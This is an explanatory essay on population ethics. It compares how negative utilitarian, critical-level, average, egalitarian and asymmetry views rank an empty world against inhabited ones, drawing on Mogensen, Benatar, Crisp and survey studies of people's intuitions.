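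The view does better when people already exist, because most of them want to go on living, and even painless killing frustrates that preference. Arrhenius and Bykvist raise two doubts. The first is that a dead person no longer has preferences, so it is unclear that anything is frustrated once everyone is gone. Defenders can answer that events may go against our wishes without our knowing it, as when a friend spreads lies about us that we never discover. The second doubt, which is harder to answer, is that many small frustrations over a long future may add up to more than the frustrated wish to live.

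The same reasoning applies if early deaths and violated rights count as bad in themselves. Suppose each early death adds 100 units of badness. Painlessly killing the thousand people in Near-paradise would then add 100,000 units and prevent one headache, so it would be clearly worse than sparing them. But if the world would otherwise last for many generations with one early death in each, a thousand generations would contain as many early deaths as the killing. Counting violated rights has the same limitation if the aim is to minimize violations. None of these additions makes an inhabited world better than Empty, where no one dies early or has rights to violate.

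### Averages and the empty world

In *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism*, Chao (2012) proposes minimising the average frustration of preferences per person instead of the total. He accepts that killing frustrates the wish to live, but thinks minimising the total would forbid almost everyone from having children, because every child has some frustrated preferences. If the average is minimised instead, people may have a child if they expect it to have less frustration than the average person. They may not increase the population if this would leave each person more frustrated, which is how Chao avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

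If we let suffering stand in for frustrated preferences, the averages are 0 in Untroubled, 0.001 in Near-paradise, 4 in Mixed and 9 in Miserable. Empty and Mindless contain no people, so the average would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Chao does not give a rule for this case, and each way of filling the gap has a drawback:

- If the average in an empty world is zero by definition, Empty ties with Untroubled and beats Near-paradise, as it does on the strict view.
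- If the average stays undefined, the theory has no verdict on whether any inhabited world is better or worse than Empty, even when the inhabited world is Miserable.
- If we give Empty some other figure, such as 1, then Untroubled and Near-paradise are better than Empty and the other inhabited worlds are worse. But the choice of that figure does all the work, and the averages give no reason for it.

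Chao discusses a similar comparison, between a world whose only pain is one paper cut and a world that never exists. He calls the comparison fallacious because it involves imagining someone who judges existence without existing, and he adds that no one would have felt the loss of a world that had never existed. Neither point solves the problem. People who exist can compare possible worlds that contain no observers, just as they can ask whether an uninhabited planet would have been better with life on it. If the comparison were meaningless, nobody could say that Empty was better than Miserable either.

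Averaging also ranks inhabited worlds implausibly. Adding a hundred people with 8 units of suffering each to Miserable lowers the average from 9 to 8.5, so the world ranks as better even though it contains a hundred more wretched lives. Similarly, Arrhenius and Bykvist reject averaging because it makes a crowded hell no worse than a small one if everyone in both suffers equally.

Chao concedes that in a very happy future his rule could forbid having a child who would be slightly more frustrated than average. He replies that the parents' wish for a child also counts, and may be strong enough to make having the child permissible. This reply helps only where would-be parents already exist.

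### Häyry's duties

Theories of right action can also depart from the ranking of outcomes. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, proposes a negative utilitarianism with two fundamental needs: to avoid suffering, and to run one's own life. Wanting a new phone every other year is not a fundamental need. To find out whether anyone has a duty, he asks a series of questions:

- Does something frustrate a fundamental need of an individual or group?
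- If they can decide for themselves, do they accept it? If they do, no one has a duty to intervene.
- If they do not accept it, can they prevent it themselves? If they can, it is prudent for them to do so. If they cannot, others have a provisional duty to help.
- Would helping frustrate the fundamental needs of anyone else? If so, the theory defers the case to a wider ethical inquiry.

With the deferral clause, the theory departs from ordinary utilitarianism because it does not add up the gains and losses on each side. Häyry thinks it is not feasible to compare suffering with lost autonomy on one scale.

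He applies the procedure to a Big Red Button that would make humanity vanish at once. Continued existence brings frustration, but humanity can collectively accept it, in which case nobody has a duty to push the button. People who disagree, he says, may end their own lives but not other people's. If everyone agreed to let the species die out, that would be rational in his view, though still not a duty. He holds that would-be parents have a strong provisional duty not to have a child, because the child cannot accept its frustrations in advance. But their own wish for a child also counts, so the question is left to the wider inquiry.

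The procedure also addresses the asteroid that would painlessly end Near-paradise. Because the inhabitants want to live and cannot save themselves, someone who could deflect the asteroid has a provisional duty to do so, which a simple ban on killing did not establish. However, if the rescue allows new people to be born with needs of their own, there is a conflict and the theory defers the case.

None of this makes an inhabited world better than Empty. Häyry gives positive value no moral weight, and Empty contains no frustrated needs. By that standard, Untroubled ties with Empty if its inhabitants really run their own lives. The other inhabited worlds contain frustrations that Empty lacks. Häyry can explain why nobody may end those worlds, but not why it would be good to create them.

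### Lexical priority under risk

So far, the amount of suffering in each world has been certain. A tie-breaker doesn't help when there is a risk of suffering, as in the earlier gamble between Empty and Untroubled. If Untroubled has even a one-in-a-million chance of containing a single headache, its expected suffering is above zero, so Empty ranks higher however much happiness Untroubled contains.

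The tie-breaker becomes nearly useless because two options hardly ever have exactly the same expected suffering. If Empty also carries a risk, for instance because sentient life might evolve there, whichever option has less expected suffering wins. That may be the inhabited world, but its happiness would still play no part in the decision.

Threshold views have the same problem at a higher level of pain. They rank Near-paradise above Empty if nobody in Near-paradise suffers unbearably, but below Empty if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody will. Any real future with people or animals carries a larger risk than that, so these views favor Near-paradise only in an imaginary case.

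Lexical priority violates continuity, one of the standard conditions of expected utility theory, the usual theory of choice under risk. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be Untroubled, B Empty, and C a world with one headache. On the tie-breaker view, every gamble with any chance of C, however small, is worse than Empty. Someone who accepts this result can hold the view coherently by keeping separate expected values for suffering and happiness and comparing suffering first.

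A natural repair is to ignore very small probabilities. If the cut-off is one in 100,000, a one-in-a-million risk of a headache counts as zero, and Untroubled can then be the better choice because of its happiness. But many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a future contains a million people, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of suffering. The chance that at least one of them suffers is about 63 per cent. The verdict then depends on whether we apply the cut-off to each person's risk separately or to the decision as a whole.

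We could instead count small differences in expected suffering as ties. Let any difference below 0.01 units be a tie, and compare Empty with two inhabited futures:

| Future | Expected suffering | Expected happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Small town | 0.008 | 100 |
| Large town | 0.016 | 200 |

The small town beats Empty on happiness, and the large town beats the small town in the same way. But Empty beats the large town, because the difference between them is 0.016, too large for a tie. The preferences therefore go in a circle. Fixed bands avoid this by treating everything from 0 up to 0.01 as one amount, everything from there up to 0.02 as the next, and so on. But then a tiny change across the edge of a band can outweigh any amount of happiness, while a larger change within a band doesn't count.

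Another rule is to choose the future that is most likely to turn out better. Someone following it would choose Untroubled with a one-in-a-million risk over Empty, because it turns out better 999,999 times in a million. But under this rule it doesn't matter how bad the worse result is, so they would also accept a 49 per cent chance of Miserable for a 51 per cent chance of Untroubled, which a negative utilitarian has more reason than most to reject.

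A limit on acceptable risk is more promising. A future passes if its expected suffering, or its chance of unbearable suffering, stays below the limit, and we rank the futures that pass by their happiness. Untroubled and Near-paradise can then rank above Empty even if they carry some risk of suffering. But this view gives up strict priority for suffering, because it allows happiness to justify some extra risk below the limit. Its defenders also have to explain why the limit lies where it does, and whether it applies to each decision or to the whole future. A limit on the whole future will exclude any sufficiently large population unless the risk per person falls as the population grows, while a separate limit for each decision allows the total risk to grow without end as decisions accumulate.

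Anyone who finds these repairs unsatisfactory can give suffering a very large but finite weight. If one headache cancels out a million units of happiness, a one-in-a-million chance of it subtracts 1 unit, and Untroubled still scores 49. Arrhenius and Bykvist's theory also handles small risks well if we use it to calculate expected value, because a tiny chance of a bad life lowers the score only slightly. Both approaches allow a future with some risk of agony to be better than no future, which lexical views are meant to rule out.

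In the table below, the slight risk is a one-in-a-million chance that one person suffers unbearably, enough to make their life bad on the whole. None of the repairs apply.

| Version | Inhabited worlds above Empty | Above Empty despite the slight risk | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict view | None, though Untroubled ties | None | All value in happiness |
| Happiness as a tie-breaker | Untroubled | None | Near-paradise, because of one headache |
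| Tie-breaker for whole lives | Untroubled, Near-paradise | None | Concern for suffering inside good lives |
| Suffering counts double | Untroubled, Near-paradise | Both | Any guarantee that happiness cannot outweigh agony |
| Arrhenius and Bykvist's limit on happiness | Untroubled, Near-paradise | Both | Large populations with even a tiny share of bad lives |
| Threshold | Untroubled, Near-paradise | None | A smooth scale of pain, and almost all risk-taking |
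| Fehige's frustrated preferences | None | None | All value in satisfying new preferences |
| Early deaths or violated rights as added bads | None | None | Any reason to create happy lives |
| Chao's average | No verdict unless Empty has a stipulated average | No verdict unless Empty has a stipulated average | Concern for how many people are badly off |
| Häyry's two needs | None | None | A verdict when fundamental needs conflict |

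## How do other theories of population ethics rank the empty world?

Theories that give happiness full weight can also rank an empty world above an inhabited one. The table shows how five of them score the six worlds. Welfare here means a person's happiness minus their suffering over a whole life.

| World | Total | Average | Variable value | Critical level of 3 | Critical range from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
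| Near-paradise | 9,999 | 9.999 | About 909 | 6,999 | Better than Empty |
| Untroubled | 50 | 5 | About 45 | 20 | Better than Empty |
| Mixed | 200 | 2 | 100 | −100 | Not comparable with Empty |
| Empty and Mindless | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 | |
| Miserable | −800 | −8 | −400 | −1,100 | Worse than Empty |

Total utilitarianism ranks Mixed above Empty even though, on the figures used earlier, ten people there have lives at −34.

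Average utilitarianism gives Empty no score because the average would be zero divided by zero, as in Chao's negative version. If we set the score at 0, every inhabited world except Miserable ranks above Empty. The score also doesn't depend on population size, although the online guide *Population Ethics* observes that almost everyone thinks our world of about eight billion people is better than a world with one slightly happier person.

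Variable-value theories, which Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng developed in the 1980s, multiply average welfare by a number that grows with the population but levels off. The table uses 100N/(N + 100) for a population of N. This is about 9 for ten people, 50 for a hundred and 91 for a thousand, and it never reaches 100. Small populations therefore score almost as they do on the total view, and large ones almost as they do on the average view. Empty has no average, but its multiplier is 0, so any finite figure used for the average gives a score of 0.

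### Critical levels and ranges

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare before adding up:

value of a world = the sum of (welfare − c) for everyone in it.

The critical level c is the welfare at which adding a person leaves the world as good as before. A critical-level theory with c at 0 is total utilitarianism. With c at 3, Mixed scores 200 − (100 × 3) = −100, so Empty is better, even though average welfare in Mixed is positive. In general, a critical-level theory ranks a world above Empty exactly when the world's average welfare is higher than c. Population size affects only how much better or worse than Empty the world is.

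Critical-level utilitarianism can favour the empty world even where strict negative utilitarianism does not. Suppose a hundred people each have 2 units of happiness and never suffer. Strict negative utilitarianism ranks their world equal to the empty world, because neither contains suffering. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 3 subtracts 3 from each person's welfare, so their world scores −100 and ranks below the empty world, which scores 0.

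People accept a positive critical level mainly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. With such a level, adding lives barely above zero makes a world worse. It also favours long lives over short ones. With c at 3, one life at 10 adds 7, while two lives half as long, at 5 each, add only 4 in total. But Mogensen finds it disturbingly plausible that most animals, even those with lives worth living, fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The world would then be better without nearly all of them. Charles Blackorby and his co-authors proposed a lower level for species whose members have less sense of a past and a future, and a level of zero for those that live only in the present. But if ants have a critical level of zero, enough ants with barely good lives are better than any human population, so the Repugnant Conclusion follows again.

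Critical-range theories replace the single level with a range. One world is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 3, Mixed scores 200 at level 0 and −100 at level 3, so it is neither better nor worse than Empty, nor exactly as good. These theories avoid calling a world worse than nothing when everyone in it has a mildly good life, but they give no verdict on many choices. A hundred people at 0.1 and a hundred people at 2.9 are both incomparable with Empty, even though the second group is far better off.

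### Creatures elsewhere

All these scores depend on the assumption that nothing exists outside the world being scored. If the universe is full of other creatures, an Earth without life is not an empty world, and on some theories those creatures affect whether life on Earth is an improvement. Mogensen cites a 2020 result by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas that when a very large population exists whatever we do, average and variable-value theories treat added lives roughly as a critical-level theory would, with the critical level at that population's average welfare.

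If a million creatures have an average welfare of −10, adding the hundred people in Miserable, who are each at −8, raises the average slightly, which both theories count as an improvement. The real world may be similar, because most creatures that have ever lived were wild animals, and their lives may have been bad on average. In that case, these theories could favour human survival even if future people's lives were not worth living.

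### Equality and priority

Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is. On their view, a life at −10 is worse than a life at 10 is good. If the priority given to the worse off is strong enough, the ten people at −34 outweigh the ninety at 6, and Mixed ranks below Empty.

Egalitarians think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own. Larry Temkin and Shlomi Segall have discussed the surprising consequence that things would be best for equality if no more people were born. One way to measure inequality is to add up the gaps between every pair of people. In Near-paradise, if 999 people are at 10 and the person with the headache is at 9, the gaps add up to 999. Empty has no gaps, so it is better in this respect. Miserable, where everyone is at −8, has no gaps either, which shows why an egalitarian needs values besides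 equality.

Arrhenius has proposed counting pairs of equally well-off people as good, in addition to counting unequal pairs as bad. Near-paradise has 498,501 equal pairs and Empty has none, so Near-paradise may rank above Empty. Mogensen nevertheless thinks that if the egalitarian view is credible, so are the assumptions that favour Empty.

### The procreation asymmetry

Many people think there is a strong reason not to have a child who would only suffer, but no matching reason to have a child who would be happy. Jan Narveson discussed this pair of judgements in 1967, and Jeff McMahan later named it the Asymmetry. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, calls it the common-sense view. As a claim about outcomes, the Asymmetry means that adding a life below zero makes a world worse, while adding a life above zero makes it neither better nor worse.

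On this view, Untroubled and Near-paradise are neither better nor worse than Empty, and Miserable is worse. The headache in Near-paradise does not make that world worse than Empty, because the person who has it still has a good life. But no world is better than Empty just because the people in it are happy.

Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the asymmetry implies it would be better to let humanity die out. Suppose the last few people on Earth can either have children and carry on the human race or have none and let it end. Among the billions of people who might follow, a few would surely be miserable. The asymmetry counts their misery as a reason against creating them but gives no weight to the happiness of all the others.

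The argument assumes that something bad and something neutral always add up to something bad, which Johann Frick calls the decomposition principle. Mogensen replies that anyone who accepts the asymmetry already has reason to reject this principle. He first made this reply in *Do not go gentle* (2021). An abridged version of his later survey of population theories appears in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

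The reply begins with what "neutral" means. It cannot mean "exactly as good". If it did, adding a person at 5 and adding the same person at 6 would each leave the world exactly as good as before, and so the two results would be equally good. Yet being at 6 is better for that person and worse for no one. Adding a good life must therefore make a world that is not comparable with the original. Mogensen then compares three worlds, using an example based on work by Tomi Francis:

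| World | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | Does not exist | Does not exist |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

- Adding two modest lives does not make the world worse, because both are worth living.
- Replacing the modest lives with one bad and one good life seems to be an improvement. The same people exist, Beom-seok loses 2 and Csaba gains 4.
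- If Afryea alone were better than the world with one bad and one good life, it would also be better than the world with two modest lives, which it is not.

So adding Beom-seok at −1 together with Csaba at 5 does not make the world worse, even though Beom-seok's life is not worth living and Csaba's is neutral. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it absorbs the badness of Beom-seok's life.

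Leaving Afryea out gives the same result for Empty. A world with two people at welfare level 1 is not worse than Empty, and a world with one person at −1 and another at 5 is better than the world with two people at 1. Empty is therefore not better than this second world, so Holtug's conclusion does not follow from the asymmetry alone.

Whether the reply covers really terrible lives depends on which trade-offs between people one accepts. In the table, Beom-seok falls only slightly below zero. To reach Mixed from a world where the same hundred people are all at 1, ten people would have to lose 35 units each so that ninety could gain 5 each. The total would rise from 100 to 200, but many people would call this a change for the worse. Someone who agrees with them can still hold that Mixed is worse than Empty. The misery Holtug had in mind may be more like that of the ten people in Mixed than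 like Beom-seok's.

### When neutral lives absorb good things

Greedy neutrality can also cancel out a gain. Suppose Afryea is alone at 5, and adding Beom-seok at 1 would raise her to 6. She gains and his life is neutral, yet the result is not better than Afryea alone at 5. A world with both of them at 5 is better than one with her at 6 and him at 1, because it is equal and has a higher total. But the world with both at 5 is not better than Afryea alone at 5, because it only adds his neutral life. The world with her at 6 and him at 1 therefore cannot be better than Afryea alone either.

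This makes it hard for a defender of the asymmetry to show that human extinction would be bad. Mogensen points out that even if every future life were well worth living and humanity's survival were good for some other reason, such as the knowledge or art it would bring, the neutral lives might absorb that good too. Extinction would then be neither better nor worse than survival.

A critical range that starts at 0 and has no upper end produces the asymmetry and makes the absorption easy to calculate. A world with one person at −100 is worse than Empty. Adding 101 people at 2 raises the total to 102. The world now scores above Empty at a critical level of 0, but at a level of 3 it scores 102 − 306 = −204, so the two are incomparable. They would remain incomparable however happy the added people were, because a high enough critical level always makes the world's score negative.

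Broome finds the decomposition principle more compelling than the asymmetry and gives up the claim that adding good lives is neutral. He also doubts that greedy neutrality captures the asymmetry's appeal, which was that we can usually ignore whether our choices bring more happy people into existence. We cannot ignore those people if they can cancel other goods and bads. Frick has more recently tried to keep both the asymmetry and the principle by letting the ranking depend on the available options. A world where Beom-seok is worse off than he had to be is then unjust if a fairer world was available, but not otherwise. Mogensen objects that the worlds could arise without anyone choosing between them, and that it is hard to see why their ranking should change when someone does choose.

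### Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm

David Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, applies a similar asymmetry to a single life. He thinks pain is bad and pleasure is good for people who exist. If a person never exists, he argues, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. In support, he notes that we pity people who suffer in distant places but do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

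Never existing thus has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. Benatar concludes that coming into existence harms anyone whose life contains anything bad, and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life. His view ranks the six worlds much as strict negative utilitarianism does. If suffering is the only bad thing in them, Untroubled is no worse than Empty, but Near-paradise is worse than Empty because coming into existence harmed one of its thousand inhabitants. Unlike the strict view, Benatar's argument allows happiness to matter to people once they exist, but not as a reason to create them.

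Critics of the claim about absent pleasure argue that if the absence of pain can be good without being good for anyone, the absence of pleasure should be bad in the same way. Benatar replies that this position is coherent but does not explain why we think we have a duty not to create miserable people and no duty to create happy ones.

Mogensen grants Benatar's claims for the sake of argument and questions the step to his conclusion. Suppose Csaba's life has two periods:

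| Possibility | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Csaba never exists | None | None |
| A mildly pleasant life | 1 | 1 |
| A very happy life with some pain | 5 | −1 |

Benatar accepts that a life with some pleasure and no pain, like the mildly pleasant one here, is neither a harm nor a benefit compared with never existing. The very happy life seems better for Csaba than the mildly pleasant one, because the extra happiness in the first period outweighs the pain in the second. The very happy life therefore cannot be worse for him than never existing.

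To keep his conclusion, Benatar would have to either deny that it can ever be worth suffering at one time for greater happiness at another, or give up transitivity for comparisons with never existing. The first option is hard to believe, since people make such choices whenever they train for a race or go to the dentist to save a tooth. Like Holtug's argument, Mogensen's reply shows only that a life with some pain need not be worse than no life, not that it is better.

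### What it costs to prefer inhabited worlds

Total utilitarianism ranks Near-paradise above Empty, but summing welfare also leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose we add 801 people whose lives are barely worth living, at welfare 1 each, to the hundred in Miserable. The total rises from −800 to 1, and the world becomes better than Empty. If we add 10,800 such people instead, the total is 10,000 and the world is better than Near-paradise, even though the original hundred are no better off.

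A critical level of 3 avoids this version, because adding people at welfare level 1 makes the world worse. But each person added at 3.1 contributes 0.1, so adding 80,991 of them would still rank Miserable above Near-paradise. How repugnant that is depends on how good a life at 3.1 is. Average and variable-value theories also rank Miserable with 801 extra people at 1 above Empty, if we give Empty an average of 0. But they never rank Miserable above Near-paradise, however many people at 1 we add, because Miserable's average stays below 1.

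These theories do worse when other people already exist. Suppose a million people have a welfare level of 5. Adding everyone in Near-paradise raises the average to about 5.005. Adding everyone in Miserable and raising each of the million by 0.01 brings the average to about 5.009. Average utilitarianism therefore favours creating a hundred wretched people, and giving everyone else a barely noticeable benefit, over adding the people in Near-paradise. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears call results like this an extended Very Repugnant Conclusion and argue that they affect every welfare-based theory in the literature.

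Strict negative utilitarianism has its own version of this result, like the painful experiments that it justifies if they cure enough colds.

A theory can keep addition and avoid the worst of this by measuring welfare with two numbers, as Carlson does to get around Arrhenius's theorem. Nebel defends a theory of this kind in *Totalism Without Repugnance*. In the simplest version, the first number measures what is deep and important in a life, such as autonomy or meaning, and takes priority over the second, which measures minor pleasures and pains. Barely good lives then cannot outweigh terrible ones, but enough lives that are good in the deeper sense still can, so the theory allows a world with tortured people to be better than Empty.

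### An argument that happiness cannot outweigh torture

It is tempting to think that only a theory biased towards suffering could deny that. In *The weight of suffering*, which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2024, Mogensen derives the denial from principles that do not mention any such bias. The conclusion is that some lives are so bad that adding even one of them makes a world worse, no matter how many good lives come with it. He uses two main premises:

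- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- Any group of good lives can be outweighed by enough lives that are only just not worth living.

He also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are the same in both outcomes don't affect how the outcomes rank. The proof in Mogensen's 2022 working paper has two stages.

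The first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life is at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, say a thousand. Because unaffected people make no difference to the ranking, two tortured lives are then at least as good as two thousand slightly bad ones, three are at least as good as three thousand, and so on. So no number of tortured lives is worse than every number of slightly bad lives, which contradicts the first premise.

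The second stage adds the good lives. By the second premise, adding them makes the world worse if enough slightly bad lives are added with them. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together, so adding it with the good lives also makes the world worse. If we start from Empty, any world with one such tortured life is therefore worse than no world, even if everyone else in it lives superbly.

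Some philosophers find this conclusion plausible in itself and appeal to stories like Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Mogensen thinks the story is compelling because the child is wronged. His reaction changes when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city would lose its happiness only in the effort to rescue her.

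He does not endorse the conclusion and looks for a premise to reject. Giving up comparability helps little, because the other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones. Even if that number is ten billion, it is tiny compared with the 10²⁸ future people in an estimate he cites. Another option is to let unaffected people make a difference, but then, as Parfit complained, research on ancient Egypt could bear on whether to have children.

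Anyone who rejects the first premise must usually accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony, as total utilitarianism implies. Rejecting the second means holding that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. The theory with two numbers implies this, and Mogensen thinks his argument gives us a reason to take that theory more seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which campaigns for giving priority to suffering, instead defends the conclusion in *Comments on the weight of suffering*. It points out that the conclusion need not make extinction desirable once we add other principles about value.

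### Is the actual world better than an empty one?

The second premise matters greatly when judging the actual world, because most beings that can suffer are small animals. Mogensen cites estimates of ten thousand trillion ants, hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and twenty billion chickens alive at any one time. A cod may produce a million young, nearly all of which die before they can breed. Such lives may be slightly worse than nothing. If each ant's life were a millionth of a unit below zero, ants alone would contribute −10 billion, enough to outweigh eight billion people whose lives are each worth 1. On these invented welfare values, total utilitarianism ranks an empty world above ours without giving suffering extra weight.

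If the best human lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them, then animals with slightly bad lives do not show that an empty world would be better, however many there are. This argument fails if the animals' lives are much worse than slightly bad, and for many species we do not know whether their lives are bad at all.

In *Pessimism about the Future*, Roger Crisp imagines an asteroid that will destroy all sentient life on Earth at once and prevent it from evolving again. Optimists think the impact would be bad overall, pessimists think it would be good, and agnostics think we cannot tell. Without relying on animal numbers, Crisp argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the other two views, though he does not claim that it is true.

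Crisp's main example is an hour of torture by electric shock. He finds the view that no amount of happiness could make up for that hour as reasonable as the opposite view. He compares it with the view that a year of agony is worse than any number of years with a sore fingernail. He thinks knowledge, friendship and art may be equally unable to make up for the hour. Since the future will contain far more than one hour of such torture, the asteroid's impact could be good overall even if happiness has great value.

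This is a threshold view, so it faces the objection about small steps. Crisp answers that we can know that torture is agonising and a sore fingernail isn't, even if we don't know exactly where agony begins, just as we can recognise a bald man without knowing how many hairs make the difference. He also considers the objection that if the 3,600 seconds of torture were scattered across a very long and happy life, choosing death instead would seem a mistake. His best reply is that an hour of torture includes dread, humiliation and despair, which isolated seconds of pain would not reproduce. That explains why scattering the pain might make it less bad, but it also makes the threshold depend on how an experience unfolds over time and not only on how much it hurts.

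To counter any attachment to the existing world, Crisp asks whether we would prevent the creation of a new one with many billions of excruciating lives and many billions of excellent ones. A reader who would prevent it has some reason to let the asteroid hit. But total utilitarians may well be willing to create that world, and Crisp concedes that the opposite threshold is also possible, where some experience is so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering. He finds this less plausible but allows that optimism based on it could be as reasonable as his pessimism.

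Most people who compare torture with happiness have never been tortured. Crisp suggests that victims may be better judges and more likely to say that nothing could make up for the torture, though he has no survey to support this. Even victims' memories may be unreliable. Harriet Martineau, who suffered excruciating pain from a tumour, wrote in 1844 that once a pain had passed, she could imagine it no better than the healthiest person in the house could.

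## How do people weigh suffering, happiness and extinction?

Most arguments about the empty world depend on a judgement that the writer expects readers to share, such as that a thousand happy lives are worth one headache. Until recently, hardly anyone had checked how common these judgements are. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and Goodwin, 2022) reports nine experiments that did so with Americans recruited online.

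### How much happiness makes up for suffering?

In the first experiment, some of the 474 participants imagined a world of 1,000 people in which some always feel extremely happy, as if they were falling in love, and the rest always feel as if they were being tortured. Participants stated what share of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The other participants imagined a world where everyone has both kinds of experience, and stated what share of the time would have to be happy.

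People may think that torture is more intense than falling in love, so two further experiments tried to separate intensity from moral weight. One used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. The other described a world in which mild happiness and mild suffering were equally intense, so that anyone there who had an hour of each would call the two hours together neutral.

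| Happiness and suffering compared | Average share that must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love and torture | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme and extreme, on the scale | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild and extreme, on the scale | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme and mild, on the scale | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild and mild, on the scale | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild and mild, equally intense | 62% | 1.6 |

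Participants who judged shares of time instead of shares of people gave almost the same answers, 75 per cent for torture and 60 per cent for equally intense mild experiences.

A strict negative utilitarian would answer 100 per cent in every case, and the averages are far below that. When the experiences were equally intense, 37 per cent of participants said that 50 or 51 per cent was enough, which is the total utilitarian answer. The average was still above 60 per cent, so Caviola and colleagues conclude that many people give suffering extra weight and do not merely imagine it as more intense.

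By these standards, Near-paradise is clearly better than Empty. In Mixed, 60 per cent of the experience is happy, which is close to the average share participants required for mild experiences but well below the share they required for torture. Because some of the suffering in Mixed is unbearable, the average participant would probably rank Mixed below Empty, as a theory that counts suffering double does.

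However, participants seem to have asked for a comfortable majority of happy people and adjusted it only a little for intensity, rather than weighing happiness against suffering. Suppose mild happiness or suffering counts for 1 point and extreme for 100. If happiness is extreme and suffering mild, ten people at +100 and 990 at −1 give a total of 1,000 − 990 = 10, so a total utilitarian needs only 1 per cent of people to be happy. Participants wanted 62 per cent. If happiness is mild and suffering extreme, their average answer of 82 per cent puts 820 people at +1 and 180 at −100, for a total of −17,180. They therefore accepted a world that total utilitarianism ranks far below Empty, and anyone who gives suffering extra weight should rank it lower still.

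People also require a higher ratio of happiness to suffering when asked about acting to create a world. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues asked participants how much happiness a world would need before they would push a button to create it. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports an average answer of roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. A few very large answers can greatly raise such an average, but Near-paradise would still exceed it, with 10,000 units of happiness to one of suffering.

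The nearest thing to evidence for a threshold view is a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues also describe. Fourteen people considered pushing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused, and all but one said they would still refuse however many people got the pleasure. But the sample is tiny, and someone may refuse to hurt a stranger for other people's pleasure without thinking that the outcome would be worse.

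### Do people think it is good to add a happy person?

Philosophers often assume that most people are neutral about creating happy people. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, writes that many people seem to share some version of this intuition, and McMahan calls the procreation asymmetry the common-sense view.

Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine a million people whose lives are neutral, and then to add either one happy person (+100) or one unhappy person (−100). Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning "equally good". On average, they rated adding the happy person 5.06 and adding the unhappy person 3.08, so they judged the improvement to be about as large as the harm.

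In a second version with 369 participants, some started with an empty world and others with a world of ten billion neutral people.

| Starting world | Adding a person at +100 | Adding a person at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

On average, people thought one blissful person was better than no one, whereas strict negative utilitarianism treats the two worlds as equally good. Fewer than 2 per cent of participants said the questions made no sense to them or that they did not know how to answer. Chao may be right that such comparisons are fallacious, but most people do not notice a problem.

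The added person was as happy as anyone could be, so the result does not show that people would welcome a mildly happy life. Participants also had no way to say that the two worlds were not comparable, which is what neutrality has to mean if Mogensen's argument is correct. And someone can think it good to create a happy person without thinking that anyone has a duty to, so the asymmetry may be more popular as a claim about duties than about outcomes.

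A survey by Dean Spears provides some independent support for the finding. Spears asked people which facts mattered to a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent said it mattered both whether the child's life would be full of suffering and whether it would be full of happiness. Only 15 per cent said that just the suffering mattered.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the nine experiments. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, Reinstein called the work a strong start that needs follow-up. One expert, Stijn Bruers, was only weakly confident in the finding that adding happy and unhappy people is symmetrical. He expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose from, and thinks the asymmetry may appeal more to people who see that it helps them avoid a repugnant conclusion.

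### How many people should there be?

In another experiment, 789 people chose between civilisations that differed only in size. In each pair, either everyone was happy or everyone was unhappy, and the instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. They always preferred fewer unhappy people, and this preference became stronger as the numbers grew.

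When participants were asked for the ideal size of the unhappy civilisation, the median answer was 100, not zero. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may value humanity's continued existence apart from anyone's welfare. Participants may also have taken a question about a civilisation's size to mean that there had to be one.

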